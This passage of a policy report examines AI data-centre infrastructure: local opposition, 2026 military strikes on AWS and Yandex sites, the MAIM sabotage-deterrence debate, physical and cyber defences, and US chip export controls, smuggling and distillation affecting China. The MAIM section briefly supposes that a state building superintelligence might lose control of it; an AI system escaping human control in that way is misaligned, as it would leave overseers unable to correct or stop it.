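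These 41 contests are not a representative sample of the country, because questions usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Nine of the measures were also non-binding. But an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, which Cook cites, also found majority opposition, with about three in five American adults against new data centres in their area. Opposition had risen sharply in four months and was strongest among people under 30.

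### Security as an argument for building

People who want faster construction argue that such votes put national power at risk. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) argues this in its title, and the White House's proclamation on the pledge says data centres must be built in America so that the country does not come to rely on foreign industries. The argument depends on the combined effect of many local decisions. A town that refuses a campus avoids the noise and water use, and gives up only a tiny share of whatever the country gains from more computing. If enough towns refuse for that reason, the country has less capacity than most of its citizens might want.

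It is uncertain how much capacity local opposition has blocked or delayed. According to Data Center Watch, more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in New York when Hochul acted. That is about 8% of the 148 gigawatts of connections that the central Berkeley forecast implies for the whole country in 2030. But many requests are duplicate or speculative, and a developer refused in New York can try Pennsylvania. A pause in New York therefore delays some projects and moves others, perhaps onto PJM's more crowded grid. The same rules across Ohio, Virginia and Texas would have a larger effect, because so much of the planned capacity is there.

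Local opposition to data centres can even help national security. Smelters and steel mills in PJM's region make much of the metal used in American weapons, and if Ohio voters reject a data centre, more power is left for those plants.

Critics of the building programme say the security label is a way to get around people who have good reasons to object. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* accuses the administration and the technology companies of using it to "steamroll opposition", with Fort Bliss as its main example. Order 14318 gives this criticism some support, because a large AI data centre qualifies for federal help regardless of who uses the computers or why. Some people who care about defence also object. Shortly before the Army's November request, the group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause on data centres on public land.

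The accusation is weaker for private land. Federal orders have not cancelled New York's moratorium or the November ballot results, and EPA describes the pledge as protection for communities that "choose to welcome" data centres. Neighbours of a military base usually have no zoning vote on what is built there, though they may share an aquifer, a road and a power line with the site.

A claim that a data centre serves national security deserves more weight when it is specific. Keeping Fort Bragg running through a two-week blackout is a military benefit that officials can write into a lease and test. Being large or standing on Army land does not by itself give a commercial campus such a benefit. Its developers may still be right that the country needs the computing, but they are then asking a town to accept local burdens for the benefit of the whole country, and the town can reasonably ask to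 be paid.

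## Data centres as targets

The shortages that slow data-centre construction also make existing data centres hard to replace, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them. In 2026, military strikes put commercial data centres out of action in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia.

### Few sites, slow to replace

If electrical load is a fair guide to compute, the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database hold more than a tenth of the world's AI compute. At Epoch AI's average cost, the buildings and equipment at the New Carlisle campus alone would cost about $39 billion.

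A large AI data centre is too big to hide. Epoch AI counted cooling towers in satellite images, and governments have better images. A campus also depends on a few substations, cables and cooling plants, and losing one of these can idle a hall full of undamaged accelerators. Operators making repairs then have to wait in the same queues for transformers and memory as companies building new data centres.

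The grid may be a more attractive target than the data centres. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, Krejsa calls it the strategic choke point in the AI race and expects China to take greater risks to disrupt it as computing becomes more valuable. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on defending AI infrastructure by the think tank American Security Project, cites a US government finding from February 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. They spent ten months in the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

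### The strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, lost service in the UAE. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire, and that the fire department had cut power to the building and its generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Within two days it confirmed drone strikes, saying that two sites in the UAE "were directly struck" and that a drone had damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby, according to a Reuters report in The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Some accounts, including the American Security Project's, count all three sites as struck.

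AWS said the drone strikes on its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain caused structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages reached banking and payments. They also took down Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery service that millions of people in the UAE use, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again later that month (The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*).

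AWS has been unable to fully repair its damaged data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. On 30 April it expected recovery to take several more months, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS groups its data centres into zones, and several zones make up a region. On 15 September it said it could not restore anything held only in the Bahrain region or in one of the three UAE zones, though it was still working on the other two, as the news agency AFP reported in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The company is replacing the equipment but has given no date, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

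Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still copy. Copies in two zones of one region protected a customer against a fire or a power cut, but not against a war that reached both zones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes the same point.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas. According to the American Security Project, Iranian state media instead said that Iran wanted to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. Neither explanation mentions slowing AI development. The sites ran ordinary cloud services, and none of these reports describes the loss of a large AI training cluster.

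### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in September 2026, claiming that they supported Ukraine's armed forces. It damaged at least six late that month, and one attack cut fixed-line internet to about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Ukraine responded by targeting the companies that lead Russian AI. The dates below come from *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

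| Date in October | Site | Owner | Reported importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex, search and cloud company | Two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | 63-megawatt campus |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | One of the company's three main sites |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Due to host Russia's biggest supercomputer in 2027 |
| 18 | St Petersburg | VKontakte, social network | Serves the country's equivalent of Facebook |

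Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives the size of the Kaluga site. The site is small by American standards, with about a sixteenth of the computer load at New Carlisle, yet the attacks on Yandex disrupted cloud storage, ride-hailing, chatbots and court hearings. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre but lost three in four days. Sberbank said its services ran normally, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Some Russian commentators credited better protection.

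By 10 November Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It permanently lost the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). Restoring computing capacity is harder than restoring data, and most experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months or years.

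Mikhail Klimarev, an internet-freedom activist, claimed that the strikes set Russia "far behind" in AI, but this is unproven. At the time of the strikes, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether any supercomputer was damaged, and Russia was already behind, by up to nine months on Sberbank's own estimate. Klimarev's argument that damaged chips would be hard to replace is stronger. Yandex's machines used NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, and sanctions mean that Russia can import more only at a high price and by indirect routes. Each chip destroyed is therefore a greater loss to Russia than to a country that can easily buy replacements.

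### Sabotage as a deterrent

The attackers in the Gulf and in Russia were already at war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace between rival AI powers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who formerly headed Google and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

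*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, starts from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that built it first might gain lasting dominance over every other state, or might lose control of it. Rivals would suffer in both cases, so they have a strong reason to stop the project, and a state that knows this has a reason not to attempt it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with espionage and escalate through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that great powers are already in this position, and propose making it more stable by agreeing on what would trigger a response, opening sites to inspection and building data centres far from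 cities.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state under MAIM has to act beforehand, based on its own judgement of what a rival's project might become.

That judgement depends on detection. Large campuses are visible, and Hendrycks and Schmidt's group also count on spies and hackers to learn what happens inside them. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that buildings and chips are poor evidence of progress, since a better algorithm can produce a leap that satellites would not detect. A state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack over an imaginary one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information, and that AI companies have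 too many employees and networked computers to easily keep secrets from a determined intelligence service. The reply is persuasive about detecting whether a project exists but less so about timing, because a campus looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

Attribution is another difficulty, because a threat deters only if the rival knows who is making it, and covert sabotage is attractive because the attacker can deny it. A company whose training run fails may not know whether to blame a foreign government or a software fault, and may just start again. Overt strikes remove some of the doubt. Iran claimed the Gulf attacks, though Ukraine's military had made no public comment on the day of the Sasovo strike. MAIM could work without a public claim if the saboteur warned the other government privately, but the warning would encourage that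 government to find and fix the weakness.

The 2026 cases bear most directly on the premise that a state would actually strike. They show that governments regard commercial data centres as acceptable targets in wartime. But Iran was already under American attack, and Ukraine and Russia had been fighting for over four years. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China in peacetime would mean starting a war with a nuclear power over an AI system. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that such threats would be stable, since they put pressure on each side to act early in a crisis. The defenders answer that most of the responses are milder than bombing, and that a state facing permanent subordination would accept great risks. The milder responses are more believable but do less damage.

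Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), questioned whether sabotage could reliably stop a determined rival, which could keep copies of its models and continue elsewhere. Most of Amazon's customers did continue elsewhere, but training is harder to move than a cloud service, and the sites in the Gulf were still out of service after six months. A single strike would therefore probably delay a leading project rather than end it. For Hendrycks and Khoja, a delay may be enough if it buys time for negotiation. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states may have too little time to respond if they wait until AI is rapidly improving itself, so the trigger for an attack must come earlier. An earlier trigger would expose more projects to attack that were never a bid for dominance.

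MAIM therefore plausibly explains why rivals would spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects, but it gives weaker grounds for expecting the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It also conflicts with ordinary defence, because the bunkers, guards and dispersed sites that would protect a country from an attack like Iran's would make its AI projects harder to stop. A rival that relied on the threat of sabotage might act before these defences were finished.

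### Dispersal and spare capacity

Spreading computing over more sites limits what any one attack can destroy, and it also reduces the spare capacity needed to keep working afterwards. Suppose an operator has n equal sites and wants to carry its full load after losing k of them. The survivors must have room for everything, so:

**spare capacity, as a share of the load = k ÷ (n − k)**

| Sites | Sites lost | Spare capacity needed | Cost for a 1 GW load at $38 billion per GW |
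|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | $38 billion |
| 6 | 1 | 20% | $7.6 billion |
| 11 | 1 | 10% | $3.8 billion |
| 6 | 3 | 100% | $38 billion |

The last row resembles the position of Yandex, which has five or six data centres, depending on the count. A company that plans for one failure needs modest reserves, but planning for a coordinated attack can double the cost.

The formula works for inference but poorly for the largest training runs, which operators cannot easily split between distant sites. Adding sites also gives operators more to guard. Krejsa warns that moving inference into smaller facilities near users may enlarge the attack surface.

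Spare capacity is expensive and slow to build. The American Security Project reports that about 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and that only about 1% of existing capacity was available. An operator short of chips and power has little reason to leave either idle. It is cheaper to fill the reserve with work that can be stopped at short notice. The AI Action Plan recommended roughly this when it proposed giving the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in an emergency.

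Copies of data cost far less than spare computers, and they would have prevented much of the permanent loss in Bahrain and Russia. Yandex now makes backups by default and has opened data centres at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The copies must be kept out of the war's reach. Ukraine keeps critical data in allied European countries, while Russian law requires companies to store it in Russia. That rule was meant to reduce dependence on foreigners, but it left Russia more exposed to attack. A small country has to choose between these risks, but the United States is large enough to keep distant copies on its own territory.

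### Guards, bunkers and air defence

Fences, staff checks and guards are quick to add and cost little compared with the computers they protect. They address the threats that the American Security Project considers most likely at American sites, insiders and domestic attackers. The Project cites an industry survey in which 61% of data-centre professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024. Private operators have no general federal duty to run background checks on people with access to AI hardware or to report intrusions.

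Fences do not protect data centres from drones. Russian air defences failed to protect the Yandex sites, and Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too little air defence for so large a country. The United States has fewer hostile neighbours, but its stocks of Patriot interceptors are low after the war with Iran, and any battery assigned to a data centre is unavailable to defend a base or a city.

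Burying the equipment gives stronger protection. Ukraine is moving some of its data centres underground, and the UAE is considering doing the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Excavation would add time and cost to a project that already takes about two years, and a buried hall must still bring in power and release its heat at the surface. Burial therefore suits a small government facility better than a gigawatt campus.

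The US government has moved slowly on its own secure data centres. The Action Plan called for security standards for military and intelligence data centres, but these had not appeared by June 2026, according to the American Security Project. That month, NSPM-11 ordered a roadmap for high-security facilities and allowed agencies to help companies protect their own. The commercial data centre planned for Fort Bliss would be inside a military perimeter.

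### Data centres as critical infrastructure

A White House memorandum of April 2024 lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and communications, and assigns a federal agency to each. Data centres are not one of these sectors. The American Security Project's main finding is that, as a result, no agency is responsible for studying the risks to data centres or leading the response to an attack. It also found that agencies oversee water, power and computing separately, although a failure in one can stop the others. It ranks power disruptions, physical strikes and cyberattacks as the gravest threats. The threat from cyberattacks has grown as attackers have begun to use AI tools.

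It recommends making AI data centres the seventeenth sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with minimum security standards, compulsory incident reports and more money and staff for the agency. It also recommends a permanent body to coordinate the regulators of water, energy and communications. President Trump could create the new sector by amending the memorandum, which makes this the fastest and cheapest of the proposals. Protection would come later, from the rules and inspectors. Hackers spent ten months inside Littleton's utility even though energy and water had been designated sectors for years.

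The American Security Project's proposed threshold, Executive Order 14318's 100 megawatts of new load, may also be too high. It would focus attention on the largest AI campuses but exclude a site the size of Kaluga.

Its budget is harder to justify. It calls for at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI computing and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences by 2030. The larger figure is based on a consultancy's report about meeting demand for compute, and the smaller one on a commercial guide to construction costs, so neither is an estimate of the cost of surviving an attack. At Epoch AI's average cost, $500 billion would buy about 13 gigawatts, which would improve security only if operators kept some of it in reserve. The $2 billion is about a twentieth of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. Even if the defences required several times that amount, standards, staff checks and backups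 would be affordable, and agencies could introduce them long before anyone could build a second set of data centres.

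## How the constraints differ in China, Europe and the Gulf

The scarce input differs by region. China can power far more accelerators than it can obtain. In parts of western Europe, the grid has no spare capacity for large new data centres, and American companies supply most of the chips and cloud services. The Gulf states have fuel, land and money, but need US licences to buy advanced chips in bulk.

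| Place | Scarcest input | What it has plenty of | Who controls the scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Advanced accelerators, especially their memory | Electricity | The United States and allied suppliers |
| Ireland and West London | Grid connections | Customers and investors | Grid operators and regulators |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Licensed accelerators | Fuel, land and capital | US Commerce Department |

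### China's power and its chips

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice the US total. Its output grew by around 600 terawatt-hours that year, nearly as much as the 649 terawatt-hours that all American data centres would use in 2030 under the central Berkeley forecast.

A country with spare power can run inefficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of computer load. That is 476 per megawatt, against about 1,160 at Colossus 2, so the same computing takes 2.4 times as much electricity. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* says some provinces reportedly cut power prices by up to half for large sites that use Chinese chips. At half price, using 2.4 times as much electricity would raise the power bill by only 20%.

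Even at Horinger's efficiency, the roughly two million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 would have needed five or six gigawatts including cooling, about half a per cent of the country's average generation.

Chips are much scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, made 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips will provide as much compute as about 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, while NVIDIA's output that year will be equivalent to 23 million. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as NVIDIA in 2026, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

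Memory explains most of the shortfall in numbers:

| Ascend model | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory in place of HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of these chips would use HBM made in China, and a third of the total depend on foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026.

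Chinese HBM production is growing fast, and Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, NVIDIA's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, partly because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap of about 99 to 1, so if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the total computing power of the chips it makes could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's.

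China looks stronger when measured by chips instead of compute. According to the research firm IDC, Chinese firms supplied 1.65 million of the roughly four million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 (The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). For the first half of 2026, IDC gives NVIDIA 34% of the market and Huawei 28% (TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put his company's share at zero (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). The 34% and zero figures cannot be measures of the same thing, and it is unclear how many NVIDIA chips still reach China legally.

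About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). The first estimate is based on where chips went and the second on who bought them.

### Four years of changing controls

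The United States has deliberately worsened China's chip shortage by limiting the quality of the chips China can buy and its access to the equipment and memory needed to make its own.

| Date | US action | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips, more countries and Chinese firms abroad | Tighter |
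| December 2024 | Licences for HBM | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences for NVIDIA's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser, until China restricted imports |
| November 2025 | Wider company blacklist suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter in practice |
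| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres serving Chinese firms | Tighter |

The October 2022 US rule covered chips above set performance levels. The government refused licences to send them to China by default, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). NVIDIA designed slower chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the limits to cover them. The 2023 revision also extended the controls on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

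NVIDIA then designed the H20 for China. By the time Washington restricted it in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the price of an H100, although the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than this comparison suggests. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then limited H20 imports itself, presumably to protect the market for Chinese chips.

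The United States and China also bargained over their export controls. In November 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In return, China suspended its October restrictions on rare earths and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and other materials (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*).

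The largest relaxation came on 15 January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming it would refuse sales of the H200 and similar chips to China (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Exporters must certify the sales will not materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity from American users. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to the US (Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)).

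That cap still allows China to obtain a large amount of computing power. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output in 2026.

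### The rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them. It can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. A May 2026 analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount of rented compute between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is what Chinese customers were known to rent, and the upper figure is everything that might be available on the commercial market.

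Chinese firms may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's worldwide chip licensing system, which left it unclear whether these subsidiaries still needed a licence. Quartz (2026) reports concern that some had acquired Blackwell chips without one. On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to them (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

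The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, covers renting access to advanced chips. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

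"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

**1,979 × 8 = about 15,800 units per H100**

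**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s**

Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. For NVIDIA's newer B300, the limit is about 220 chips, or three full racks drawing some 400 kilowatts. Chinese firms can still rent enough chips for small projects, but not enough to train a frontier model. They cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting the work across data centres, because BIS treats linked data centres that operate together as one.

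The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the exporter reports the sale and the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unusually high, and threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Another provision, introduced after dies made by TSMC ended up in Huawei's 910C, gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip designed by a firm in a restricted country needs no licence.

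The stated reasons for these limits on compute mostly concern misuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The title uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents.

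The rule's effect depends largely on how officials apply it. They will consider applications for overseas data centres case by case, as they do for H200 exports to China, so generous licensing could undo much of the effect. If they are strict about data centres abroad but generous about exports to China, a Chinese company could receive H200s in China but be refused the use of the same chips in Malaysia, where an American supplier might monitor them.

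### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese labs

Chinese developers expect the November rule to hurt them. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the new restrictions could delay the model until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes severe pressure on Chinese labs.

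These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's is a forecast about a complete loss of access, which has not happened. Companies may also exaggerate the harm to win help from Beijing or relief from Washington. But the rental market shows signs of the change. Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell 7% from its end-of-October level, to $7.19 an hour. That fall is consistent with a sudden loss of Chinese demand, though a price change over a few weeks is weak evidence on its own.

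Z.AI's delay was due partly to chips and partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation saves compute because the stronger model's owner has already done the long trial and error that made those answers good. Chip controls don't stop it because only text crosses the border.

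Because of distillation, hardware figures alone understate what Chinese labs can achieve. The labs still need chips to train and run their own models, and they lose their source of examples when the company whose model they are distilling blocks their accounts. The crackdown on distillation and the rule on overseas data centres are now taking effect at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much each contributes to any slowdown.

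### Smuggling and substitutes

Smuggling has been the most direct way around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The total of 660,000 combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, adds up the chips that indictments and news reports said had left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, is based on the estimated number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sold. The total gives more weight to the first estimate because some of its cases include specific quantities.

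The largest case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Known allegations, most of which courts have not yet ruled on, cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The main uncertainty is the share of diverted chips that investigators detect. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

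Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

The controls still hinder Chinese buyers despite leaks on this scale, because smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price and come without a dependable supply of spare parts. But if a third of China's compute is smuggled, the controls have been much weaker in practice than the rules suggest. C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, lists other gaps, including resale through third countries and the lack of a permanent law behind the controls.

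Another objection is that scarcity pushes China to build its own industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip development, and that the shortage probably encouraged many of the efficient methods in China's openly released models. Z.AI's latest release, GLM-5.4, may be an example. The company says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters.

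The argument about efficiency is stronger than the one about chips. Any developer benefits from cheaper training, but one that cannot buy more hardware has more reason to look for it. Chinese chipmaking was already growing before 2022 with heavy state support, and Beijing's own limits on the H20 suggest it would have favoured domestic chips anyway. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese firms will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136% in a year. These chips are still much slower, and many of Huawei's rely on foreign memory.

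The controls have reduced China's compute more clearly than the quality of its models. Chinese companies still compete with American ones using a small fraction of the hardware, helped by rented and smuggled chips and by distillation. The November rule is the first serious attempt to stop them renting chips, and its effect will not be visible until models now in training are due for release.

### Europe's grids and foreign suppliers

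Europe can buy the best chips, so its developers are more often short of places to connect them to the grid than of the chips themselves. Ireland's data centres used 5% of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and contracts already signed could raise the share to 31% by 2034, according to Marciniak. Data centres also use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, but the state can draw on a much larger regional grid.

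The Irish regulator now requires grid operators to consider whether a proposed site is in a congested area. A new data centre must also provide generation or storage that matches its maximum demand from the grid, and add renewable supply. This protects other customers, but it means developers must wait for turbines and other equipment.

In West London, the shortage has affected housing. Grid operators there allocated capacity to whoever applied first, and data centres along the M4 motorway took much of it. From 2022, some housing developers in Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow heard that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth and electrification also added to demand.

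The British government has tried to steer new data centres to places with more power. Its "AI growth zones", announced in January 2025, offer faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and later ones include sites in Wales, Scotland and north-east England. A zone in Scotland can use wind power that transmission lines often cannot carry to southern England. But companies that need to be close to London's financial firms may still prefer to wait for a connection there.

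Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, a step the United States has not taken. The status puts data centres alongside energy and water in government planning and gives operators more support during attacks and outages. It does not give data centres more electricity. American companies own some of the largest sites it protects.

The European Union has focused more on public investment. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", large shared sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, all five would have a computer load of about 1,050 megawatts, almost the same as Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Building them at Epoch AI's average cost would take about $40 billion, so the fund would need to attract a lot of private money.

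These sites would still depend on American chip designers. In its August 2025 trade agreement with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. ASML gives Europe some leverage over chip production, but Europe could not use that leverage quickly to obtain finished accelerators. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

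Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, such as rules on where companies store data, from operational sovereignty, the ability to run and control the systems. Europe is much stronger in legal sovereignty. A European court can order an American cloud company to protect its customers' data, but such an order does not help a hospital or ministry if the company withdraws the service.

Even friendly suppliers can limit access to chips. The US AI Diffusion Rule exempted ten of the EU's 27 members from its caps on chip purchases, but not the other 17, which include Poland and Portugal. Companies had 120 days from the rule's publication in January 2025 to comply (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)). The Trump administration dropped the rule days before that deadline, so the caps never took effect, and the November 2026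 rule formally repealed it.

### The Gulf as a host

The Gulf states have cheap gas, sunny land for solar power and state funds large enough to pay for whole campuses. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt for use by OpenAI and others. Saudi Arabia created a state-backed company, Humain, which agreed to buy several hundred thousand NVIDIA chips over five years.

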